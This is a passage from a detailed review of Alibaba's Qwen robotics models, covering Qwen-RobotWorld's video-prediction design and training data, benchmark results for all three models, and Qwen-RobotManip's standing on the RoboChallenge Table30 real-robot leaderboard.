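It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from Qwen-RobotNav, because the planner chooses where to look and produces the answer. FAST-EQA answered with GPT-4o, a much older model than Qwen3.6-Plus. The team could have separated the two contributions by testing Qwen3.6-Plus with a different navigation model, or FAST-EQA with Qwen3.6-Plus, but it did neither.

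The available comparisons suggest that the choice of planner affects scores. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3.6-Plus, while keeping the same navigation model, added between 1.6 and 2.6 points on the three tests. In Memory-EQA, replacing a small Qwen model with GPT-4o added 3.9 points on MT-HM3D and 3.5 on HM-EQA. But a stronger model doesn't always help. In Explore-EQA, an older system, GPT-4o did worse on HM-EQA than a model with 7 billion parameters. *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026) found that its method improved results most when paired with stronger language models, which suggests that the planner and the exploration method can reinforce each other.

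The notebook may matter even more. Adding memory to all parts of Memory-EQA raised its score on MT-HM3D from 34.3% to 51.2% with the same language model. Alibaba's system combines a newer planner, a notebook and a new navigation model, and any of the three could account for much of its lead in accuracy. The low step count is better evidence for Qwen-RobotNav itself, because that model is meant to drive efficiently, but a planner that picks the right room first also saves steps.

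### Trials on real robots

The team also tested Qwen-RobotNav on real robots, including the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. In an exhibition hall where the model hadn't trained, a robot dog followed conversational directions from a mock living room to a medical room 21.78 metres away. After another command, it walked backward to roughly where it had started, though the team doesn't say how far from that point it stopped.

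The team shows four examples of more precise instructions in an apartment. In one, the robot stopped at the nightstand on the left side of the bed, as instructed. In another, it turned around before leaving for the living room.

The green umbrella errand tested the two-level system. The user named the shop, Cotti Coffee, but gave no route, so the planner used landmarks, including an Alibaba logo, to work out where the robot was. The robot reached the shop and found a green umbrella there. *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列，三大模型让机器人学会“边走、边看、边思考”*, a launch-day article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a similar search by a Go2 for a misplaced suitcase.

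These trials demonstrate that the system can work outside a simulator, but the team gives no number of attempts, success rate or comparison with another model. Readers can't tell from the pictures how often the robot reaches the medical room.

The team measured the 4B version's response time on the Go2. Each prediction took an average of 196 milliseconds with the model on a remote server, including the time to send images over the network, and 204 milliseconds with the model on a computer carried by the robot. Both setups give the robot about five new plans a second. The onboard computer's response times were more consistent, which the team considers better for following a moving person.

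## How does Qwen-RobotWorld predict the result of a robot's action?

Qwen-RobotWorld generates its video predictions from a picture of a scene and a sentence describing an action. It can also start from two to four camera views of the same scene, or from text alone.

### Why the action is a sentence

Describing actions in words avoids the problem of incompatible robot recordings. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* gives the example "grasp the red cup and lift it vertically", which describes the same event whether a two-fingered gripper, a humanoid or a human hand lifts the cup. One network can therefore train on all of them, as well as on cars and indoor robots. It can also learn from videos that have no movement data. A video of someone cooking doesn't include joint angles, but another model can describe the actions in words.

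The Qwen team didn't compare this approach with a version of Qwen-RobotWorld that takes actions as numbers. Two later projects offer some evidence. *H3-World* (2026) describes a model that generates video of a game world from a player's key presses. When its developers fed the key presses directly into the video network, the character and camera responded weakly or inconsistently in their example clip. When they turned the key presses into text, both moved correctly. A keyboard has only a few keys, so naming them loses almost nothing, whereas a robot arm can move in endlessly many ways.

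*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned the numerical actions in seven robot datasets, six simulated and one real, into sentences and trained a single world model on all of them. The model predicts a compact numerical summary of the next image instead of the image itself. A planner using it to choose actions in five simulated tasks succeeded 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 64.6% for the best of six competing methods, which had a separate model for each kind of task. On the real-robot dataset, the shared model scored 40.2 against 43.0 for the best competing method, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The models also differed in other ways, so describing actions in sentences may not explain the whole gain, but it clearly didn't prevent the model from learning about robots with very different bodies.

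### What a sentence leaves out

A sentence describes a movement less exactly than numbers do. "Lift the mug" could mean raising it 5 centimetres or 30, at any speed, with any grip and along any path. An action chunk from Qwen-RobotManip specifies the path and how far the gripper opens.

Suppose two chunks differ by a centimetre, so that one closes the gripper on the mug's handle and the other just misses. Previewing them in Qwen-RobotWorld would require describing them in words first, and both might be described as "the gripper grasps the mug". The model would then probably show a successful grasp both times. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a video that looks plausible but doesn't match the action has limited value for controlling a robot.

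The Qwen team wanted each caption to be precise enough for the model to predict the next state without any measurements from the robot. The longer captions describe the path, speed and force of a movement. But the software that wrote the captions could only estimate speed and force from the video, and half the captions used in training were short and left out most of these details. The team doesn't report whether the model predicts a 10-centimetre lift when asked for one.

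Another way to keep the precision is to leave the numbers in the sentences, as Song and colleagues did with "move 2 left and 4 up". They also tried replacing the numbers with "slightly", "far" or no modifier, and showed examples in which the planner still reached its goal. Rough descriptions may be good enough when a planner only has to pick the best of several options.

Other systems end by producing numerical commands for the robot. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that generate a video and then use an inverse dynamics model to work out which commands would produce the movement in it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia that combines the two steps. It was trained to predict the video and the commands together, so it can control a robot directly. The Qwen team cites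 this paper for the view that language is the most general way to represent an action, but DreamZero doesn't rely on language alone.

### The parts of the model

Qwen-RobotWorld has a text encoder, a diffusion transformer and a video autoencoder. The autoencoder is a pair of small networks, one that compresses video and one that restores it.

| Part | Parameters | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | Turns the sentence into numbers |
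| Autoencoder, first half | 54 million | Compresses the starting picture |
| Diffusion transformer | 20 billion | Turns noise into compressed video |
| Autoencoder, second half | 73 million | Turns compressed video into frames |

This is almost the same design as Qwen-Image, Alibaba's image generator. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists a diffusion transformer of the same size, also with 60 layers, the same frozen encoder, and an autoencoder with the same parameter counts. Its developers wanted Qwen-Image to be a basis for future video models. Qwen-RobotWorld may well be one of these, which would explain why it uses an older release of Qwen than the other two models in the suite. The Qwen team doesn't say whether it also reused Qwen-Image's weights.

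The autoencoder follows the design of Wan, Alibaba's video generator. According to *Wan* (2025), it shrinks a video by a factor of 8 in height, 8 in width and 4 in time. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) explains that the autoencoder compresses the first frame by itself and the rest in groups of four, so 81 frames become 21 time steps.

The Qwen team gives a limit of 48,360 video tokens for Qwen-RobotWorld, but doesn't give the resolution or clip length of its output. That number exactly fits a video of 832 by 480 pixels with 121 frames, which lasts about five seconds at 24 frames per second. Other combinations are possible, but this format is common for such models.

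### From an instruction to predicted frames

Suppose the starting picture shows a robot arm above a table with a white mug and a spoon, and the instruction is "From a camera beside the table, a single robot arm grasps the white mug by its handle and lifts it."

1. **The encoder processes the sentence.** Qwen2.5-VL produces 3,584 numbers for each text token, and a small connecting network converts them into the 3,072 that the diffusion transformer uses. In the team's description, the encoder receives only the text, so nothing yet links the word "mug" to a place in the picture.
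2. **The autoencoder compresses the picture.** The 832-by-480 image becomes a grid of 104 by 60 points. The model groups these two by two, which gives 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. Each covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. **The model adds noise for the future.** The other 120 frames correspond to 30 time steps of 1,560 tokens each. These 46,800 tokens start as pure noise.
4. **The diffusion transformer removes the noise.** The team trained it by flow matching, like Qwen-RobotManip, so it moves from noise to video in several steps. In each step, all the tokens pass through its 60 blocks. It treats the starting picture as already free of noise and leaves it unchanged, so the video begins with the real scene.
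5. **The autoencoder restores the frames.** The 31 time steps become 121 frames.

In a good prediction, the gripper would come down during the first second or two and close on the handle about halfway through. In the last frame, the mug would be in the air, still white and upright, and the spoon would be where it started.

### How the text guides the video

The diffusion transformer links the word "mug" to the mug in the picture. Each of its blocks has two streams with separate weights, one for text tokens and one for video tokens. In the attention step, where tokens exchange information, the block joins the two streams into one sequence so that every token can draw on every other, and each draws most on those that seem most relevant. For example, a patch showing the mug's handle can use the words "grasps" and "handle", as well as the patches that show where the gripper was a moment earlier.

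Information also flows from the video to the text. Over the 60 blocks, the numbers for "mug" can change to reflect this particular mug and its place on the table. In Qwen-RobotManip, by contrast, the output of the vision-language model stays fixed while the action expert uses it.

The tokens also need to carry their positions, or the model couldn't tell the start of the video from the end. Each part of the attention step compares tokens using 128 numbers, with 16 assigned to time, 56 to height and 56 to width. Time gets fewer because neighbouring frames are similar.

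Many image and video generators use a much smaller text encoder, such as T5 or CLIP. The team gives two reasons for using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model instead. It should understand complicated instructions better, and it has already learned that robot arms are rigid, among other facts, which should prevent arms from bending or stretching in the video. The second reason is weaker because the team also credits Qwen-RobotWorld's training on still images with keeping objects in shape, and it reports no test that separates the two effects.

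### Several cameras in one wide picture

A single camera often misses the important moment. When the gripper closes, the arm may hide the mug from the camera beside the table, while the camera on the wrist has a clear view. The predictions for the two cameras have to agree, for example on whether the mug is in the gripper or on the table.

Qwen-RobotWorld places the camera views side by side in one wide picture and generates them all together. Attention works across the whole picture, so a patch in the wrist view can draw on patches in the table view. DreamZero also joins its camera views into a single frame. Neither model needs new parts to do this.

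However, this design doesn't force the views to agree, so the model has to learn from examples that the mug on the left and the mug on the right are the same object. The team shows sets of generated views that match well, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

The views also share the token limit. Three views at 832 by 480 pixels would need 4,680 tokens per time step, which would limit the clip to 37 frames, or about a second and a half. Each view has to be smaller for a longer clip to fit.

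### Replacing a person's hands with a robot's arms

The team also trained Qwen-RobotWorld to turn a video of a person doing a task into a video of a robot doing it. This feature, Scene2Robot, could produce robot training data without a physical robot. In addition to text, the model receives the original video with the person's hands masked out and a simulated video of the robot arm making the right movements. It then generates a realistic video of the robot working in the original scene.

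In the one application where the robot has to follow a particular movement, the team used the simulated video along with language, because the video shows the exact path and words alone would not specify it.

To make training examples, software tracked people's hands in first-person videos and converted the hand movements into gripper movements. It then erased the hands and drew one of 14 kinds of robot arm in their place. The drawn arms lack realistic shadows and reflections, so the team added about 80,000 simulated episodes, each rendered both plainly and realistically, so that the model could learn to turn plain renderings into realistic ones.

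### Embodied World Knowledge, the training dataset

The team's dataset, Embodied World Knowledge, contains about 8.6 million pairs of video and text, with more than 200 million frames. The table gives approximate numbers.

| Type of data | Pairs, in millions |
|---|---|
| Handling objects, one camera | 4.3 |
| Handling objects, two to four cameras | 1.6 |
| Driving and indoor navigation | 0.2 |
| General images and video | 2.5 |

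Most of the examples of handling objects come from public collections, including DROID and RoboMIND, which Qwen-RobotManip also used, and EPIC-Kitchens, which shows people cooking. The team added its own recordings from a two-armed ALOHA robot. Most of the data shows real places, but some comes from simulators, since a world model meant to replace a simulator has to be able to imitate its look.

Altogether the team counts more than 20 robot bodies and more than 500 kinds of action. One collection, RoboCOIN, supplies 15 of the robots.

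The team gathered 1.74 million driving clips totaling 2,405 hours, about 70% of which came from Nvidia. Only a fraction of the clips can have reached the final dataset, since driving and navigation together make up about 200,000 pairs. The navigation data is smaller, with 6,064 simulated trips through 134 indoor scenes and less than six hours of video.

Before captioning, the team cut long recordings into single actions with a clear start and end. If a clip stopped while the gripper was still closing, the model might learn that "pick up the mug" ends with the mug on the table.

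A captioning model then described each clip in five layers. For the mug, they might look like this:

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The mug should end up off the table |
| Action | Seen from beside the table, the gripper moves down, closes on the handle and slowly lifts |
| Physical result | The mug leaves the table and stays upright |
| Long caption, 50 to 100 words | All of the above in one paragraph |
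| Short caption, 15 to 30 words | The instruction in the worked example |

The first three layers prepare the captioning model to write the last two, a long caption and a short one. Training uses only these two, each half the time, so the finished model should accept both detailed descriptions and brief commands. Every caption has to name the camera's viewpoint, because "left" in a wrist camera's image may be "right" in another camera's.

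Another language model checked the captions for accuracy and detail, and people reviewed some of them. When captions for one type of clip, such as clips of pouring liquids, kept failing, the team rewrote the captioning instructions for that type and tried again.

### From general video to robots

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned how the world generally looks and moves. It started with still images, which teach the shapes of objects, then learned to generate video from text and from a starting picture. The team describes the general data for this stage as over 200 million "observation samples" from 14 video platforms, but doesn't specify whether a sample is a clip or a frame. This stage also included videos of people using their hands, to prepare the model for robot arms.

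The second stage concentrated on robots. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotWorld* divides it into four phases:

1. handling objects, seen by one camera
2. more viewpoints, including wrist cameras
3. several views joined into one picture
4. harder material, such as pouring, folding, long tasks, driving and navigation

General images and video made up 30% of the data throughout this stage, to keep the model from losing what it had learned in the first. Ordinary object handling made up about 63%, joined camera views about 3.5%, and driving and indoor robot navigation together about 3.5%.

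One of the team's main claims is that handling objects, driving and navigation each teach the model different physics, and that training on all three improves each of them. This is possible but hard to accept without a test, because only 35 in 1,000 training examples are of driving, and they may not teach the model much about lifting a mug. Training a second model without the driving data and comparing the two would test the claim.

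The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* contains no such comparison and no ablations. Its benchmark scores are only for the finished model, so they can't show whether the large encoder, the detailed captions or the order of the training phases made a difference.

An ablation by Song and colleagues gives some support for keeping general data in the training mix. Adding ordinary images and videos to their robot data raised the average planning score from 59.3 to 61.6. The benefit was larger when they reworded the actions, for example from "move the gripper" to "shift the robot hand". The score then fell by 6.8 points for the model trained only on robot data, but by 0.6 for the one also trained on general data. Their model is far smaller than Qwen-RobotWorld and doesn't generate video, so the size of the effect may differ. But both models must understand instructions that people can phrase in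 many ways, and robot recordings with standardized captions contain little of that variety.

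## Are Qwen-RobotWorld's predictions accurate enough to be useful to robots?

In the Qwen team's tests, Qwen-RobotWorld matched recorded robot movements more closely than its rivals did, and it usually followed instructions well. The team proposes using the model's videos to make training data, test control models and choose actions, but it reports no experiments on whether the videos help robots in any of these ways.

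### Results on four video benchmarks

The other models tested were general video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, and world models built for robots, such as LVP, WoW and Nvidia's Cosmos. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Judge | Score | Place | Nearest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMBench | Mostly how well the video matches a recording | Software | 4.60 | 1st of 11 | LVP, 4.05 |
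| DreamGen Bench | Following instructions, physical plausibility | A VLM for instructions; not stated for physics | 4.952 | 1st of 6 | LVP, 4.758 |
| PBench | Picture quality, physical understanding | Software for pictures, a VLM for the rest | 0.804 | 4th of 11 | Sora 2, 0.805; Cosmos, 0.802 |
| WorldModelBench | Following instructions, picture quality, physical plausibility | Not stated | 8.99 | 3rd of 11 | Veo 3, 9.25; Cosmos, 8.94 |

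EWMBench has 21 samples from seven tasks in which the order of the steps matters. Its overall score is the sum of eight scores.

| Score | Qwen-RobotWorld | LVP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene stays consistent | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.887 (WoW) |
| Shape of the arm's path | 0.566 | 0.425 | 0.425 (LVP) |
| Speed and acceleration | 0.343 | 0.043 | 0.349 (Sora 2) |
| Path and timing together | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.623 (LVP) |
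| Variety | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.080 (Cosmos) |
| Shared wording in descriptions (BLEU) | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.259 (Kling) |
| Similar meaning (CLIP) | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.910 (Sora 2) |
| Logical order of events | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 (Wan2.6, Kling) |

The three movement scores account for about 0.49 of the 0.55-point lead over LVP, and the score for speed and acceleration alone accounts for 0.30. Without it, Qwen-RobotWorld would still be first, by about 0.25. It ranks eighth of 11 on meaning and tenth on variety. Low variety may not matter much in a model that is supposed to predict what one particular action will do.

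With only 21 samples, one video can change a score noticeably. LVP's 0.952 for logical order matches 20 correct videos out of 21. Veo 3 and Sora 2 both got 0.947, which matches 18 out of 19, so the team may not have scored every model on the same number of videos.

DreamGen Bench tests models on videos of the GR1 humanoid robot in new places, with new objects and performing new behaviours. Qwen-RobotWorld led on three of the six scores, including both for new objects. It came third at following instructions in new places (0.793, against GigaWorld's 0.933) and for new behaviours (0.832, against LVP's 0.889). WoW's videos of new behaviours were also more physically plausible, scoring 0.809 against Qwen-RobotWorld's 0.781. The comparison includes only robot world models, so Qwen-RobotWorld's first place doesn't show that it beats Sora 2 or Veo 3.

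On PBench, half the score comes from questions about what happens in the video, covering subjects such as robots, driving and physics. Qwen-RobotWorld ranked third on these questions, behind Veo 3 and Kling. It ranked seventh on picture quality and last on visual appeal. The team explains that its model generates video at a lower resolution than general video generators, and says this is high enough for controlling robots.

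Qwen2.5-VL judges the PBench questions and the instruction scores on DreamGen Bench. It also interprets instructions inside Qwen-RobotWorld. If it misinterprets an instruction, it could make the same mistake when judging and approve the wrong video. The team doesn't report checking the results with a different judge.

On the 350 test cases of WorldModelBench, Qwen-RobotWorld scored 2.33 out of 3 for following instructions, behind Veo 3 (2.52) and Wan2.6 (2.50). It ranked seventh on picture quality and second on physics, where it scored 4.94 out of 5, behind Kling.

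The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* describes this as perfect physics in "all four categories", but the benchmark has five. The fifth, penetration, checks whether objects pass through each other, which is important for a robot that has to close its fingers around a mug. Qwen-RobotWorld scored 0.94 on it, slightly below Kling, Sora 2 and LVP. Three of the perfect scores mean little, because every model got at least 0.98 for Newton's laws, fluids and gravity. The perfect score for conservation of mass is more impressive, because only Kling matched it and the other nine models scored between 0.48 and 0.93.

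The team also reports "strong" zero-shot results on RoboTwin-IF, its own test of following instructions, but shows only pictures from it. It also provides only pictures for its examples of driving and indoor navigation, and for a comparison with LVP and Cosmos on four tasks for a Unitree humanoid, such as wiping up a spill and putting fruit on plates of matching colours.

### Convincing video can still be physically wrong

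According to the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a major shortcoming of world models that take instructions in ordinary language is that they emphasize how the video looks, and may show rigid objects bending, objects disappearing, or contact that the robot couldn't produce. For example, a video could show a mug rising in a gripper that never quite closed on the handle. A viewer might not notice, but a robot that copied the movement would leave the mug on the table.

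Qwen-RobotWorld's results partly answer this objection. The model had the least attractive pictures on PBench but the most accurate arm paths on EWMBench, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Its score for conservation of mass also suggests that objects rarely disappear. But the arm can follow the right path while the mug slips or passes through a finger, and the movement scores don't measure that.

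VLMs are often poor judges of such details. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models on simulated tasks for two-armed robots. A VLM rated the contact between robot and objects as more realistic in videos from Google's Veo 3.1 (0.79) than in videos from Ctrl-World, a robot world model (0.62). But when software compared the arm's path with the correct one, Veo 3.1 scored 0.12 and Ctrl-World 0.48. Training probably explains part of that gap, because the researchers trained models on the benchmark's own data if their training code was available, and Veo 3.1 is a closed commercial model.

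*RoboWorM (2026)*, a benchmark with 1,605 episodes, also found that VLM judges and standard scores miss large errors in the robot's movement and inconsistencies between camera views in some convincing robot videos. *RoboPhys-3D (2026)* adds that earlier benchmarks don't reconstruct the generated scene in 3D and compare its motion with what really happened.

Visual quality scores are still somewhat useful for judging predictions. In *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people rated predicted videos from 0 to 3 against recordings of the same attempts by real robots. Across the world models tested, visual quality scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with these ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This is partly because the ratings gave an extra point for a clean, realistic video. Scores for a steady background and stable textures had negative correlations,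 because a video in which nothing moves does well on both. A VLM's score for the contact between robot and objects had a correlation of −0.11, so it didn't help identify the better models.

The scores from VLM judges are therefore weak evidence that Qwen-RobotWorld's physics is right, though none of this shows that it is wrong. The movement scores on EWMBench deserve more weight, despite the small sample.

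All four benchmarks also evaluate only the predicted video. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* and found only four that turn a prediction into a robot's action. They classify EWMBench and WorldModelBench among those that don't, and argue that a high score on such a test is no evidence that a robot would complete the task.

### Making training data

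The most developed of the three uses is making videos to train robot models. The Qwen team shows Scene2Robot turning videos of people into videos of eight robots doing the same tasks, but doesn't report training a robot model on those videos.

Shang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with six other world models. Each model generated 25 examples per task, and a second network inferred the robot's commands. The researchers then trained π0.5 on these examples and tested it 100 times on each task in a simulator. Success rates are in percent.

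| Source of π0.5's training examples | Adjust a bottle | Ring a bell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 |
| TesserAct | 1 | 35 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15 | 41 |
| Vidar | 13 | 53 |
| RoboMaster | 7 | 68 |
| WoW | 45 | 71 |
| Original recordings | 77 | 66 |

For ringing a bell, examples from RoboMaster and WoW were about as good as the original recordings. Their success rates were slightly higher, but chance could explain the difference. Examples from the other four models led to lower success rates, between 21% and 53%. For the bottle, even the best generated examples were much worse than the recordings. So a world model can supply useful training data for one task and nearly useless data for another.

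WoW did best here but scored below Qwen-RobotWorld on all four of the Qwen team's benchmarks. Qwen-RobotWorld might therefore be an even better source of data, or the benchmarks might measure something else. Shang's team found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's overall video score and the usefulness of its data. If that figure comes from these six models alone, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost perfect.

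Results on real robots are worse. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) used six world models to make training data for a two-armed AgileX robot. With data from Vidar, the robot succeeded in 40% of its attempts to pour water, but no other model's data got it above 10%. The best result for wiping a table was 10%. With data from three of the models, the robot never succeeded at either task. One of these was TesserAct, which had reached about 35% in two simulated tests. The researchers made only 10 to 20 attempts per condition, but the results are low enough that good scores in simulation clearly don't ensure success on a real robot.

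### Testing a control model inside predicted video

Developers could also use a world model to test a control model without a real robot or test room. The control model chooses a movement, the world model generates the images the robot's cameras would record next, and the control model responds to those images. Repeating this would let developers compare many versions of a control model.

The Qwen team proposes this use but doesn't try it. One obstacle is that Qwen-RobotManip's action chunks would first have to be turned into sentences, which may not distinguish a good grasp from a near miss.

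The successful examples come from world models that take the robot's commands directly. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of π0.5 of varying quality and tested them in a simulator and in two world models, Ctrl-World and a version of Cosmos. Ctrl-World's results tracked the simulator's closely, and Cosmos's tracked them less well. Both world models gave higher success rates than the simulator. The researchers suspect that the world models had learned too much from successful attempts, which would make them likely to show a robot succeeding when it would really fail.

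Ma and colleagues found that the way a command enters the network strongly affects how well the model follows it. A small version of Wan scored 0.158 for following the correct arm path without any commands, 0.162 when it received them through attention, and 0.353 when they were drawn as a map lined up with the image. Qwen-RobotWorld also receives its action through attention, as a sentence. It is much larger and uses a different form of attention, so the result may not apply to it, but it is a reason to test how precisely the model can be controlled.

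A long test is also harder than a single clip, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next and small errors add up. Ma's team found that over 40 seconds, general video models often began well and then lost track of the camera's position or an object's identity. The Qwen team's benchmark results don't include such a test.

If a world model is accurate enough, a robot model can practise inside it. Jin's team let a control model learn by trial and error in seven world models, which didn't include Qwen-RobotWorld, and then tested it in an ordinary simulator. At best, this practice raised its success rate from 44% to 75% at ringing a bell and from 55% to 71% at adjusting a bottle. Practice in the simulator itself raised those rates to 87% and 79%. On a real robot lifting a bottle, practice in the two best world models raised average progress through the task from 10% to 25%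 and 30%. These gains are encouraging for world models in general, but they aren't direct evidence about Qwen-RobotWorld.

### Choosing an action by previewing it

In the third use, a planner would have Qwen-RobotWorld generate a video of each possible action, then choose the action with the best predicted result. The team's evidence is a set of video pairs. Both videos in a pair start from the same picture, but their instructions differ by one key word or phrase, such as the object, the destination or the type of action. In each pair, the videos differ as the instructions require. This suggests the model can respond to a change of wording, though the team doesn't say how often it does.

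A preview of an action is useful only if it shows failure when the action would fail. Suppose a planner must choose between lifting a full mug by its handle and pushing it across the table from the top. If the model shows both working, the videos don't help the planner choose, however realistic they are. A developer could check for this problem by giving the model instructions for attempts that failed in reality and counting how many of its videos show the failure, but the team doesn't report such a test.

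Shang and colleagues tested a related method, in which a world model generates one video of the task and another network turns it into commands. The best success rates were 20% for adjusting a bottle and 35% for ringing a bell, compared with 77% and 66% for π0.5, which outputs movements directly. The correlation between models' video scores and their success rates with this method was only 0.36, though this too was probably calculated from just six models. On Jin's real robot, the best results were 30% for pouring water and 50% for wiping a table. The 50% came from CogVideoX, a general video generator whose success rates on the simulated tasks were no higher than 16%.

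LaLa-World, the model from Song and colleagues, provides better evidence for previewing because a planner used it to choose among actions described in sentences. But LaLa-World doesn't generate video, and the sentences included the exact distances to move.

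## Do outside tests and later models support the claim that the suite leads?

Outside tests support Alibaba's claim best for Qwen-RobotManip, which in June 2026 had the top score in its category on an independent real-robot benchmark. Almost all of that lead came from one of the four robots. By November, the highest success rate on the benchmark was nearly 70%, though possibly under easier rules. Qwen-RobotNav lost first place on one navigation benchmark in July. The outside comparisons of world models covered earlier don't include Qwen-RobotWorld.

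### Thirty tasks on four real robots

Researchers at Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, built RoboChallenge, an online service for testing models on real robots. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks, from putting a cup on a coaster to making a vegetarian sandwich. The tasks are split among the two-armed ALOHA and three single-armed robots, the ARX5, the UR5 and the Franka. Each model gets ten attempts at each task, according to the *Leaderboard* of PRM-as-a-Judge, an outside project that rescored the attempts from RoboChallenge's published videos.

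The benchmark has two tracks. In the specialist track, a team trains a separate model for each of the 30 tasks. In the generalist track, it trains one model per robot to handle all of that robot's tasks. The generalist track is harder and closer to Alibaba's stated purpose for its model.

The Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on RoboChallenge's own demonstrations and entered it in the generalist track under the anonymous name Lira_generalist. It succeeded in 135 of its 300 attempts (45%). The runner-up in the team's table, DM0, succeeded in 37%, and π0.5 in 17.67%.

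This is better evidence than the team's own trials, because RoboChallenge chose the tasks and supplied the robots. The organisers also had no obvious reason to favour Lira, since DM0 is Dexmal's own model.

Alibaba had a second entry, Atlas. 李 reported on launch day that Lira and Atlas were two versions of the manipulation model and held the first two places. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* lists results only for Lira and doesn't specify whether Atlas was, for example, the variant that takes its own recent actions as input.

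### One robot accounts for the lead

The table gives the number of successful attempts on each robot, calculated from the success rates in the team's report.

| Robot | Attempts | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA (two arms) | 110 | 46 | 21 | 25 |
| ARX5 | 110 | 51 | 50 | 14 |
| UR5 | 60 | 31 | 35 | 12 |
| Franka | 20 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 135 | 111 | 53 |

Qwen-RobotManip had 25 more successes than DM0 on the two-armed ALOHA robot and one fewer on the three single-arm robots combined. This is good evidence that it was better than DM0 at two-armed work, but it doesn't show any advantage with one arm. It was well ahead of π0.5 on every robot.

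The Qwen team credits its training data for the two-armed results, which seems plausible because most of what the model trained on involved two arms. The robot recordings include 6,744 hours from two-armed robots and 3,808 hours from single arms. The team also made about 24,800 hours of video in which a pair of robot arms replaces a person's hands.

Results for individual tasks vary even more. The table shows successes out of ten.

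| Task | Robot | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a faucet | ALOHA | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Put a pen in a pencil case | ALOHA | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Pour fries onto a plate | ALOHA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrange paper cups | ARX5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | ARX5 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Stack coloured blocks | UR5 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Hang up a toothbrush cup | UR5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Shred scrap paper | UR5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
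| Press three buttons | Franka | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the five generalist models in the team's comparison, only Qwen-RobotManip poured the fries. The left arm has to hold the box steady while the right arm opens it, and then the robot has to pick up the box and tip it. DM0's right arm never got into position to grasp the box. Qwen-RobotManip was also the only model to make a sandwich, but only once in ten attempts.

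Qwen-RobotManip failed every attempt at eight of the 30 tasks. None of the five models ever managed three of these, which were watering a plant, sticking tape to a box and pressing the three buttons. At least one rival succeeded at least once on each of the other five. The drawer task is the most surprising failure, because Qwen-RobotManip had opened a drawer and put a block in it five times out of five in the team's own trials. Those trials used a different robot and probably a different drawer, and they came after nearly 23 hours of demonstrations.

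A high partial-credit score can hide a failure to finish the task. On wiping the table, Qwen-RobotManip had the highest partial-credit score of the five models, 72.5, but never finished the task. π0.5 scored only 28 but finished once.

The team highlights six hard tasks, including the fries, the sandwich and the paper cups, on which Qwen-RobotManip averaged 36.7% and earlier generalists averaged 5%. The comparison depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. On six others (opening the drawer, putting shoes on a rack, finding green boxes, hanging up the toothbrush cup, shredding paper and stacking blocks), DM0 averaged 85% and Qwen-RobotManip 48%.

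The lead of 24 successes would probably hold if RoboChallenge repeated the same 30 tasks, but a different set of 30 could well reverse it, because the gap between the two models varies so much from task to task.

The choice of robot can also change a ranking. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later evaluation on real robots, tested five models on five tasks with a small arm called the SO-101. The top model succeeded in 82.4% of attempts and the runner-up in 77.6%. On a laptop-closing task with a Franka arm, the same top model succeeded in 4% of attempts and the runner-up in 68%.

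The Qwen team also reports that Qwen-RobotManip often tried again without any instruction to do so when a grasp slipped or an object landed in the wrong place, a behavior that the scores don't measure directly. In one attempt at sorting electronic products, it dropped the object twice and succeeded on the third try. DM0 also tried three times in the team's example but never got a firm grip, so retrying isn't unique to Qwen-RobotManip. The team suspects that its model learned to retry from demonstrations in which people made mistakes and corrected them.

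### The leaderboard since June

The lead on Table30 changed several times in the benchmark's first year, according to 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026), published on 16 November. Over that year, the highest success rate rose from a little over 40% to nearly 70%.

智东西 doesn't name the leading model or its track. The starting figure probably came from a specialist, because no generalist seems to have reached 40% before Alibaba's entry. The Qwen team treats DM0's 37% as the previous best for a generalist. Qwen-RobotManip may still be the best generalist if the current leader is also a specialist, but otherwise it is now about 25 points behind the leading generalist.

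Even in June, Qwen-RobotManip's first place was only among generalist models. The Qwen team specifies this in the body of its report, but the summary states only that the model "ranks 1st in RoboChallenge". Someone who needs a robot for a single job, such as stacking bowls, could train a specialist and would want to know how Qwen-RobotManip compares with other specialists. The team didn't enter the specialist track with Lira, and its report doesn't list any specialist scores.

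*StarVLA-α* (2026), which appeared two months before Alibaba's launch, also reported Table30 results, in which its model did better than π0.5 and π0 on most of the four robots. The Qwen team's Table30 comparison does not include that model, although the team used an ordinary version of StarVLA as a baseline in many other tests.

### Newer tests of robot arms

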